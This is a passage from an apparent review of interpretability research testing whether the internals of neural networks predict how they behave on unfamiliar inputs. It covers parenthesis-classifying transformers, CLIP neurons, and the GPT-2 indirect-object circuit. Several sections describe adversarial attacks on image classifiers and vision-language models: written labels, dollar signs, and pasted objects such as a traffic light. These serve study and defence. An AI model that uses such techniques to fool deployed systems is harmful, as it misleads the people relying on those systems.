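| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Opened so far, o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far, c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has two opening and two closing parentheses, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol is a closing parenthesis that has no matching opening parenthesis.

No string like this appeared in training. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could classify all of them correctly by following either rule. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 networks for each combination, varying the starting weights and data order. All 270 networks reached at least 99%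 accuracy on new strings that, like the training strings, satisfied both rules or neither.

The out-of-distribution test consisted of 1,000 strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Li and colleagues scored each network by the share it rejected, so a network that followed the counting rule perfectly would score 0% and one that followed the nesting rule perfectly would score 100%. They found three clusters:

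- **Counting.** Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 61 of them had only one layer.
- **Nesting.** Twenty-eight networks rejected at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected them all. None of the 28 had a single layer.
- **First symbol.** Eighteen networks accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They accepted strings such as `())(` and rejected strings such as `))((`, for an overall score of about 55%. All 18 were one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

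Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or does not, but only 112 of the 270 networks are such clear cases. Many networks only leaned towards one rule, and the scores of three-layer networks varied enormously.

The first-symbol networks must have used a different computation on familiar strings than on unfamiliar ones, because their first-symbol rule would be right on only about three-quarters of the familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived in these networks, which learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. In support of this, they found that many one-layer networks that ended up counting had gone through a similar first-symbol phase. If they are right, a researcher who studied one of these networks only on familiar strings could correctly describe its computation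 there and still mispredict its answers to strings like `))((`.

### Reading the rule from attention

Each network outputs its classification at a marker after the last parenthesis, so Li and colleagues examined how its heads attended from that marker. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only position 3 is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than any non-violation, or gives every violation less attention than any non-violation.

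Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Nearly all such heads were of two kinds. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. In `()))`, for example, positions 3 and 4 are violations and the string ends on one, so a sign-matching head attends more to those two positions. In `)(((`, only position 1 is a violation, so the same head attends more to positions 2, 3 and 4. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching kind and 9% had only the violation-detecting kind.

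No hierarchical head appeared in the first layer of any network. This makes sense because whether a position is a violation depends on the symbols before it, and a first-layer head scores each token before that token has received any information from others. This limitation may also explain why one-layer networks never learned to follow the nesting rule.

Networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings usually leaned towards nesting on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. However, rejecting more than half is a weak test of whether a network follows a rule, and about a third of the networks that passed it had no hierarchical head.

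Some of this association could reflect how Li and colleagues trained the networks, so they compared three ways of predicting whether a network belonged to the nesting cluster. One checked for a hierarchical head. Another used five general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight a head gave to any token. The third used only the hyperparameters (the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay). The table gives the probability that each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where 0.5 is chance.

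| Basis of prediction | Randomly held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen how similar networks turned out, the hyperparameters predicted behaviour better than internals did. Internals did better on unseen combinations, but there the hyperparameters had almost no chance. All the networks in each held-out group shared the same depth and weight decay, so only the number of heads could tell them apart, and this had no significant effect on which rule they followed. The second column still shows that attention can help distinguish networks that had the same training settings. A separate breakdown supports this, since in every multi-layer setting that produced a wide range of scores,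 the median network without a hierarchical head scored no better than the bottom quarter of those with one. Li and colleagues did not test a method that combined heads with hyperparameters, so it is uncertain how much this would improve on hyperparameters alone.

The five attention statistics do not involve violations or nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. Good predictions therefore did not require understanding what the attention patterns meant. To use the statistics, however, Li and colleagues had to fit a classifier to networks whose out-of-distribution behaviour they already knew. Someone without such examples could still guess the nesting rule from a hierarchical head.

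Li and colleagues also tried the approach on 79 larger transformers that turned statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "My cat who doesn't sleep does purr". The main-clause rule gives "Does my cat who doesn't sleep purr?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my cat who sleep does purr?" The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, but they generalised differently, as identically trained language models can.

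Here the predictor was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 8 of the other 20 (40%) did too. The difference is real but smaller than in the parentheses experiment. It is also harder to interpret, because the main clause's auxiliary was always the first auxiliary in the familiar sentences, so a network that followed either rule might attend to it.

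### How much of a forecast this was

Li and colleagues based their predictions only on familiar inputs and checked them on held-out networks, so in form these were forecasts. But they had designed the task around two known rules and looked for attention patterns that matched one of them. They do not report fixing the definition of a hierarchical head before they saw how the networks behaved on the unfamiliar strings.

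The study also lacks a behavioural baseline. The networks classified familiar strings almost identically, so those classifications alone would have given little basis for predicting how the networks would differ on novel strings. Their degrees of confidence might have been more informative. Anyone who can state both rules can also find out which one a network follows by running it on a few strings like `())(`. Internal evidence would be more useful when nobody has thought of the rival rules, but researchers would then also have less idea which patterns to look for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable structure is harder to find when the possible out-of-distribution behaviours are unknown.

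### Predictive heads that work against the rule

To test whether hierarchical heads help carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a network attend equally to all the tokens available to it. In networks with violation-detecting heads, this ablation reduced the share of out-of-distribution strings that the network rejected, as expected if the heads supported the rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, it increased that share, so these heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence indicated that a network followed it. Ablating one head at a time produced the same pattern with smaller effects.

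This result is limited to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings, whereas the forecasts relied on behaviour on familiar strings. About 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were no longer hierarchical on the new ones, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to consistently favouring violations. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Most of the evidence used in the forecasts may therefore have come from heads that supported the rule, or came to support it on the new strings.

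The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across networks, its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

There may also be a simpler reason. A network can classify every familiar string by counting parentheses, which requires only equal attention to all tokens. If each opening parenthesis contributes +1 and each closing one −1, the average is zero exactly when the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. Removing a head that matters only for nesting would then not reduce accuracy on familiar strings.

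Wen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that equal attention can even be enough for nesting. For example, a first layer could average the symbols up to each position, which reveals whether that position is a violation, and a second layer could check whether there were any violations. This may be why some networks leaned towards nesting without a hierarchical head. It also means a researcher who looks only at attention patterns can miss the rule.

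In the question experiment, ablating the predictive heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and did not change accuracy on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

### Whether a predictor has to be a cause

Li and colleagues defend their approach as instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that a scientific model is meant to predict what we observe, whether or not the things it describes are real. On this view, researchers can treat attention patterns as signs of the rule a network follows without claiming that the patterns carry it out. They compare this with genetics, where observational studies have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. A doctor could use that link without believing that hair colour affects pain.

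In an earlier workshop version of the study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that their results challenge the idea that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour. The later emphasis on prediction is easier to defend, because a sign-matching head can help us predict that a network will reject `())(`, but it hardly explains the rejection if removing the head makes rejections more common.

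A proponent of causal methods could reply that the correlation must itself have a cause. Red hair predicts a response to painkillers presumably because the same genes affect both. Similarly, Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Until researchers know which explanation is right, they can't tell when the correlation between head and rule will no longer hold. A developer who penalised this attention pattern during training might remove the warning without changing the behaviour.

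This is a good reason to want the cause, but causal experiments have a similar weakness here. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to the effect on unfamiliar ones, so a researcher who had established the head's causal role in distribution would still have had to test whether it played the same role out of distribution. The parentheses experiment also doesn't show that non-causal traces are generally the better guide. Li and colleagues cite work on language models in which causal features predicted errors on shifted inputs better than non-causal ones.

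The causal critic's point matters most to someone who has only one network. Li and colleagues could measure how reliably hierarchical heads predicted behaviour on unfamiliar strings because they had hundreds of networks to test on them. The developer of a single large model can't check a correlation this way, and would need some other reason to believe that a pattern seen on familiar inputs indicates how the model will behave on new ones.

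## Attacks on image models built from their internal features

Li and colleagues could check their attention patterns against hundreds of small networks. A researcher with one large network can instead use what she finds inside it to design an input that should make it fail, then test it. Several groups have done this with image classifiers, and others have since tried it with language models. Each attack is a prediction about an unusual input that anyone can check. But people also find attacks by guessing or by computer search, so a successful attack supports the internal description only to the extent that the attack would have been hard to find without that description.

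### How CLIP compares an image with text

OpenAI announced CLIP, a general-purpose image model, in January 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into a list of numbers called an encoding. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and text from the internet so that a picture and its caption would get similar encodings.

CLIP can sort pictures into categories the user chooses, without further training. Stanislav Fort describes the steps in *Pixels still beat text*, a 2021 blog post. The user supplies a picture and a short description of each category, such as "cat" or "bird". CLIP encodes them all, compares the picture's encoding with each description's, and returns the category that matches best.

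Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the neurons inside the image network. They approximate the match between a picture and a description as

score = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x lists the activations of neurons near the end of the image network, t is the encoding of the description, W is a fixed matrix, and ‖x‖ and ‖t‖ are the lengths of x and t as vectors. For a given description, Wt assigns a weight to each neuron, so apart from the scaling the score is a weighted sum of activations. The approximation ignores where things are in the picture.

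Suppose there were only two neurons, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to money. The description "dog" gives the dog neuron a weight of 1 and the money neuron a weight of 0, and "piggy bank" does the reverse. A photograph of a dog might activate the dog neuron at 3 and the money neuron at 0.5, so, before scaling, "dog" scores 3 and "piggy bank" scores 0.5. If something else in the picture raises the money neuron to 4, "piggy bank" scores higher, 4 to 3, even though the dog neuron is as active as before.

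Goh and colleagues checked the approximation on words for emotions. They used it to find the neuron that should contribute most to each word's score, increased that neuron's activation while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score went up. Their prediction about altering the network was correct, and the attacks tested whether similar reasoning worked for new pictures.

### The neuron for piggy banks and dollar signs

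Many of CLIP's neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Goh and colleagues call these multimodal neurons. One of them responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider".

To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers looked at the dataset pictures that activated it most, artificial pictures optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense separately, and they could not yet interpret the remaining 6%.

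Neuron 1330 responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string `$$$`. If this neuron has a large weight in the score for "piggy bank", adding dollar signs to a picture of something else should raise that score, perhaps by enough to change the answer. OpenAI reports that this attack made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

### How often written words changed the answer

Goh and colleagues call these typographic attacks. They first took several common objects, attached handwritten labels that named something else, and had the model classify photographs of them. The labels often changed the classification. For example, the model classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. Goh and colleagues present the tests as a proof of concept and acknowledge that these give little idea of the attack's success rate.

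To measure it, they added the same text, in the same eight places and a consistent font, to 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They classified the results with a linear probe on CLIP's activations instead of comparing encodings with descriptions. A linear probe also uses weighted sums of activations, so much the same reasoning applies. Without any added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if the target category ranked first with the text but not without it.

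| Added text | Target category | How the researchers found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Looking at neurons | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Searching category names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Looking at neurons | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| `$$$` | piggy bank | Looking at neurons | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Their most successful attacks reached 97%.

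Adding dollar signs made the model classify only about a third of the photographs as piggy banks. Knowing what a neuron responds to may help predict which category's score will rise, but the model's answer changes only if that score becomes the highest. Whether it does depends on how strongly the text activates the neuron and on the many other neurons that contribute to the scores. When Goh and colleagues built a classifier that used only about three neurons per category, the right category was among its top five answers just 56.4% of the time.

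A neuron's responses can also be consistent with more than one outcome. The neuron that led the researchers to try the word "trash" responds to both waste containers and necklaces, so the word might have made the model classify pictures as either. The model classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. Predicting which category would prevail would have required knowing at least the weights between the neuron and each category.

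### Whether the neurons suggested the attack

Goh and colleagues present typographic attacks as an idea that came from the neurons. They saw how strongly the neurons reacted to text and wondered whether handwriting alone could fool the model. But the article's list of author contributions suggests that the idea came more from the model's behaviour. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks "upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images". Chelsea Voss then ran the tests that confirmed the attacks worked.

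Someone who knows that written words influence a classifier could probably guess, without studying its neurons, that the wrong word might produce the wrong answer. General knowledge of the training data supports the same guess. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* explains that captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, so relying on those words helps a model trained to match pictures with captions. Fort showed how strong the influence is using only CLIP's inputs and outputs. He added a handwritten label with the correct category to every test picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

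The contributions list doesn't include how the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and they may have looked at neurons to do so. The list therefore doesn't prove that behaviour alone led to the attack, but it makes the case a poor example of a failure that only internal evidence could have revealed.

The narrower claim that Goh and colleagues used neurons to choose their attack text is easier to assess. Of the nine attacks they list, three came from looking at neurons. The other six used the words "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library", which they found by going through all the ImageNet category names and keeping short ones that worked. That search requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network.

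Studying the neurons produced attack text that does not name the target. But a person might think of "meow" for a cat without studying them, and "trash" is an obvious choice for a waste container. Dollar signs are a less obvious choice for a piggy bank, but they had the lowest success rate in the table. Goh and colleagues do not report how often an unrelated word, or the words "piggy bank", would have produced the same answer. Without that comparison, the results show that studying the neurons led to some attacks that worked, but not necessarily to better ones than a person could have guessed.

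Later researchers used automated search to find indirect attacks of this kind. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* covers misleading graphics as well as text that doesn't match the target category. In some cases the attacks succeeded every time, and attacks found on one model were up to 90% effective on others.

### Failures that the neurons did and did not point to

Neurons might be more useful for finding failures that nobody is looking for. OpenAI describes one neuron in CLIP that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and another that associates the Middle East with terrorism. It suggests that developers could use such findings to catch problems before deploying a system. Finding such a neuron is a good reason to test the model, but OpenAI does not report how often CLIP makes the mistakes one would expect from these neurons.

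The lack of a relevant neuron is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron or a way to break the concept down into simpler ones such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the model represents San Francisco across many neurons in a more complicated way. A developer who found no San Francisco neuron would have been wrong to conclude that CLIP couldn't recognise the city.

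Fort also found behaviour that the idea of text-reading neurons does not readily explain. He took pictures that already had the correct label written on them and changed CLIP's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Adding a fresh copy of the label restored the correct answer, but further small alterations could change it again. One natural explanation is that the pixel changes stop the network from reading the text. Fort tested this by changing only the pixels inside the label, or only those outside it, but Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter that the results were unclear.

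Shah also questions whether the answer "iPod" is a mistake. CLIP has to choose a single category for a picture that contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and it may represent both. The writer Gwern Branwen later pointed him to tests in which better-worded descriptions made the attacks much less effective. Shah took these results as evidence that CLIP distinguishes an apple with a label on it from an iPod.

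Forecasting CLIP's answer from the image network also requires knowing how the user will word the descriptions, because the descriptions determine the weights in the formula. The same neurons with the same activations can therefore lead to different answers.

### Pasting one picture into another

Other researchers have used internal features to choose pictures, rather than words, that should mislead a classifier. In a copy/paste attack, pasting one natural image into another makes the classifier give an unexpected answer. These attacks may be better evidence than the word "iPod" on an apple, because few people would think of trying some of the combinations.

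In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues used a map of the features in an image classifier to design attacks on it. To make the map, called an activation atlas, they collected activations from a very large number of images, grouped similar ones, and generated a picture to represent each group. The part of the atlas associated with great white sharks included something that looked like a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the picture a great white shark.

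In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described each neuron by a logical combination of concepts, such as "water but not blue", and used the descriptions to decide what to paste into an image. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues point out in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) that this method does not let an attacker target a chosen category. They also consider copy/paste methods difficult to compare objectively, because the existing ones either cannot target a chosen category or need a person to interpret the results.

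Casper and colleagues began with an automated search. They used a generator, a network that produces realistic pictures from lists of numbers, and attacked a standard ImageNet classifier called ResNet50. The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose the kind of picture to attack, such as bees, and the wrong answer to aim for, such as "fly".
2. Adjust the numbers inside the generator until it produces a patch that makes the classifier give the wrong answer across many pictures, wherever the patch appears.
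3. Look at several such patches for anything that resembles a natural object.
4. Paste a real photograph of that object into new pictures and run the classifier.

The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the classifier might label any picture of a bee with colourful balls as a fly. When the researchers pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence that it was a bee to 97% confidence that it was a fly.

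A computer found the patches largely by search, using the network's weights to calculate how to improve each one. Nobody had to understand the mechanism for the patches to succeed. The prediction came afterwards, when a person looked at the patches and guessed which feature mattered. A photograph of a traffic light tested this guess, because it would have had no effect if the patches had worked through patterns that people couldn't see.

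As a control for the generated patches, Casper and colleagues pasted small photographs of the target category into other pictures. The classifier's average confidence in that category was only 0.0024, on a scale from 0 to 1. With patches cut from the centre of such photographs, it was 0.0018. An ordinary patch of this size therefore has very little effect, even when it shows the target category.

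The generated patches also worked when printed. The researchers made 100 new ones, printed the ten that had done best, and photographed each beside nine different objects, including a banana and a toaster. The average confidence in the target category was 0.312, though it varied widely. This is far above the control, but the comparison somewhat overstates the patches' advantage because the researchers did not select the best control patches in the same way.

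The evidence for the copy/paste predictions is weaker. For most of the attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images. They show results for the six of 50 pictures in which confidence in the target category rose most. They give no success rate for all 50 and do not compare their chosen objects with randomly chosen ones. Pasting ten arbitrary objects into 50 pictures and keeping the best six results might also produce some striking errors. The researchers describe this part of their evaluation as a proof of concept and call for more rigorous tests.

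They also compared their method with one, inspired by *Activation Atlas*, that generates pictures of whatever most strongly suggests a given category. They wanted to make the classifier mistake Indian elephants for African ones, but got no useful ideas from these pictures. The two species share many features, so a picture of what suggests "African elephant" may consist largely of features that an Indian elephant already has. The patches were more helpful because the search had optimised them for pictures of Indian elephants. Knowing what a network generally associates with an answer may therefore not be enough to predict an error, because a feature's effect can depend on what else is in the picture.

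### Removing the heads that read text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, studied which components make typographic attacks possible in versions of CLIP whose image network is a transformer. The transformer cuts a picture into small squares and keeps a list of numbers for each, plus one list that summarises the whole picture. The final encoding comes from this summary, so written words affect the answer only if attention heads carry information about them into the summary.

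Hufe and colleagues first trained two sets of probes on the summary at each layer, one to identify the object in the picture and the other to identify a misleading word written over it. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on that area. A head that spread its attention evenly would have given the area about 21%. Most heads were fairly close to this, but a few gave it up to three times the average. They then ablated heads in order, starting with those that attended most to the text, by setting their contribution to the summary to zero. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary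 pictures had fallen by one percentage point.

They also tested the heads' role by altering their attention directly. When a picture contains no text, these heads attend mainly to the summary itself. Forcing them to do this in pictures with text weakened the attacks, and forcing them to attend more to the rest of the picture strengthened the attacks.

The table gives results for five model sizes. The middle column shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a wrong category name added at a random position. The last two columns show the gain on two sets of real-world typographic attacks.

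| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with added text, before and after | Gain on RTA-100 | Gain on Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 6 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.5% | 8.5 points | 32.8 points |
| ViT-L | 13 of 288 | 52.4% → 65.5% | 6.1 points | 13.9 points |
| ViT-H | 30 of 384 | 53.4% → 72.3% | 11.6 points | 27.2 points |
| ViT-G | 27 of 480 | 47.4% → 64.6% | 10.0 points | 5.6 points |
| ViT-Big-G | 59 of 576 | 61.8% → 77.4% | 11.5 points | 20.0 points |

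The smallest model had the largest gain on the ImageNet photographs, 19.6 points. *Dyslexify*, a revised version of the paper, reports a maximum gain of 22.06 points and applies the method to a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one point.

This is better evidence of generalisation than the neuron attacks provide. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using text that always appeared at the bottom of a photograph, and removing them also helped with text in other positions and with attacks on real objects. The direction of the effect carried over more reliably than its size. On the Disentangling set, the gain ranged from 5.6 to 32.8 points across models, with no clear relation to model size, and a developer could not have predicted it from the attention scores.

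The description of the mechanism is also incomplete. After the ablation, the smallest model correctly classified 75.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 66.5% of those with added text. Removing the heads had narrowed this gap by about two-thirds, from about 28 points to about 9. The remaining gap may come from heads that the researchers left in place to protect accuracy on ordinary photographs.

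Defense-Prefix, a method that requires no such analysis, trains an extra token and adds it to the text descriptions to make the answers more robust. When Hufe and colleagues compared the two methods on the ViT-L model, Defense-Prefix did better on most of the typographic tests, but removing heads did better on ordinary pictures from collections other than ImageNet. The researchers suggest that training the token on ImageNet pictures improved performance on those pictures in particular, whereas removing the heads targeted the cause of the weakness. If they are right, knowing the mechanism was most useful for avoiding side effects on unfamiliar data.

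Researchers are still developing such methods, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also locates the relevant components without training. These defences test whether researchers can predict the effect of altering a network, but they all start from a weakness that has been known since 2021.

### Typographic attacks on larger systems

Many current systems connect an image encoder such as CLIP's to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. *SCAM* (2025) tests whether typographic attacks still work on these vision-language models. It contains three matched sets of pictures: photographs of objects with misleading handwritten words, the same photographs with the words removed, and the same photographs with the words added back digitally. Because the pictures are otherwise the same, a difference in the models'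 answers shows the effect of the words.

The attacks still worked, especially on models with vulnerable image encoders. LLaVA models, for example, inherited the weakness from their encoders, although a larger language model reduced it. A developer who knows that an encoder is vulnerable therefore has good reason to expect a system built on it to be vulnerable too, even before testing that system.

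This forecast requires knowing which parts a system contains, but not how the encoder processes text. *SCAM* also found that computer-added words were as effective as handwritten ones. A developer can therefore learn much of what she needs by adding words to ordinary photographs and checking the encoder's outputs.

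## Failures predicted from language-model circuits

Casper and colleagues were testing a guess about one feature when they pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. A researcher who has worked out the circuit for a whole task can attempt more by following its steps on a new input to see where they break down. Researchers have tried this with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 120 million parameters. The model is tiny by current standards, but one of its circuits is among the most closely studied in the field.

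### Choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. In every prompt, the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's name once.

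A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the recipient's logit minus the giver's:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)].

A value of zero means that the model gives the two names equal probability, and a negative value means that it gives John the higher probability. A value of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in Mary's favour (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

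Over 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. Errors on ordinary prompts are rare, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar error rate, 640 in 60,000. But the logit difference compares only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so other continuations were often likely too.

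### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attribute these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the model. On the example sentence, the main heads work as follows:

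- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared, and where.
- Induction heads also flag the repetition, using the circuit that continues repeated sequences. Previous token heads mark the word after the first "John", and the induction heads attend to that word from the second "John".
- At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, the giver) attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal to avoid that name.
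- Name mover heads, also at the final "to", would otherwise attend to both names. Because of the signal they attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever they attend to into the output.

The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Its backup name mover heads contribute little until the ordinary name movers are ablated, and then take over their function. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the ordinary name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

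The signal from the S-inhibition heads has two parts. One identifies the name to avoid, and the other identifies the position to avoid, whatever name is there. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fitted the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name's position. Similarly, t is 1 if the signal about the name is the original one, −1 if it indicates the other name, and 0 if it indicates an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

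This is good evidence about interventions on familiar sentences. The circuit also kept 87% of the original logit difference when the model's other heads were ablated. But the circuit was incomplete even on familiar prompts. Wang and colleagues found some groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference.

### What should happen when both names repeat

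If the sentence "Mary was tired" comes between the trip to the store and the gift, a reader still expects John to give the drink to Mary. But each name now appears twice, so the second step of the algorithm removes both and leaves nothing to output. If the model relied only on this algorithm, the logit difference should fall to around zero, and the model should choose the wrong name about half the time.

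The formula for the S-inhibition heads supports the same prediction. If the signals about the two repeated names cancelled out, p and t would both be zero, and so would the predicted logit difference. Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation or state how large an effect they expected. They say only that the model's reliance on detecting duplicates motivated the test.

A useful control is to make the extra sentence about John instead. His name then appears three times and Mary's once, so the algorithm gives the right answer. If performance drops only when the extra sentence mentions Mary, the drop would be hard to attribute merely to adding a sentence.

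Wang and colleagues ran both versions, using short sentences that had nothing to do with the rest of the prompt:

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Share preferring the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra mention of the recipient worsened the model's performance, as the algorithm implies, and the control did not. The probability of "Mary" fell from 49% to 36%, although someone who knew only that language models tend to repeat recent words might have expected another mention of Mary to raise it.

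These prompts play the same role as [7, 2, 5] does for the list network. In an ordinary prompt, the right answer is both the name that appears only once and the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, so a model could follow either rule. When both names repeat, only the rule about the last clause still gives an answer. A model that followed that rule perfectly would do about as well as before, while one that followed only the repetition rule would have to guess. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 76.6% of the prompts, which is better than guessing but worse than it did on ordinary prompts.

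The prompts are outside the distribution on which Wang and colleagues studied the circuit, but probably not outside GPT-2's training distribution, since ordinary stories mention several people more than once. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens on these prompts. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which could not happen in the sentences the researchers had analysed.

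### Adding a third mention

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the test and added prompts that mention the recipient three times. Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on the altered prompts, but Nainani and colleagues also tested the circuit alone, ablating everything outside it. They used 200 prompts of each kind. The second column of the table shows what the three-step algorithm implies.

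| Mentions of recipient and giver | Algorithm's answer | Full model's logit difference | Isolated circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Recipient | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| 2 and 2 | None | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| 3 and 2 | None | 1.227 | 3.174 |

Nainani and colleagues interpret the algorithm slightly differently for the last row. They take it to suppress whichever name appears most often, which would make the model answer "John". Neither interpretation gives a reason to expect the right name, but the model still preferred it on average.

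Nainani and colleagues report that the model chose the right name about 89% of the time when the prompt mentioned each name twice. This figure seems to be converted from the average logit difference rather than counted across prompts, because a logit difference of 2.118 corresponds to odds of 8.3 to 1, or a probability of 89%. It is therefore not strictly comparable with the 76.6% that Wang and colleagues report.

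The logit differences are comparable, but they disagree. With two mentions of each name, Wang and colleagues measured 1.23, whereas Nainani and colleagues measured 2.118. (Nainani and colleagues' figure for three mentions is also about 1.23, but this is a coincidence.) The two groups used different sentences, so the size of the effect probably depends on the wording, which the algorithm doesn't take into account.

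Nainani and colleagues also found that the model did better on the double-mention prompts when the recipient's name came first. They traced this to one of the previous token heads, which attends much more to whichever name appears first. The three-step algorithm treats the two orders alike, so it could not have predicted the difference.

### How ablation gave the circuit the answer

The isolated circuit did better than the full model on both kinds of altered prompt, and Nainani and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-perfect. This seems odd, because the algorithm the circuit is supposed to carry out cannot solve these prompts.

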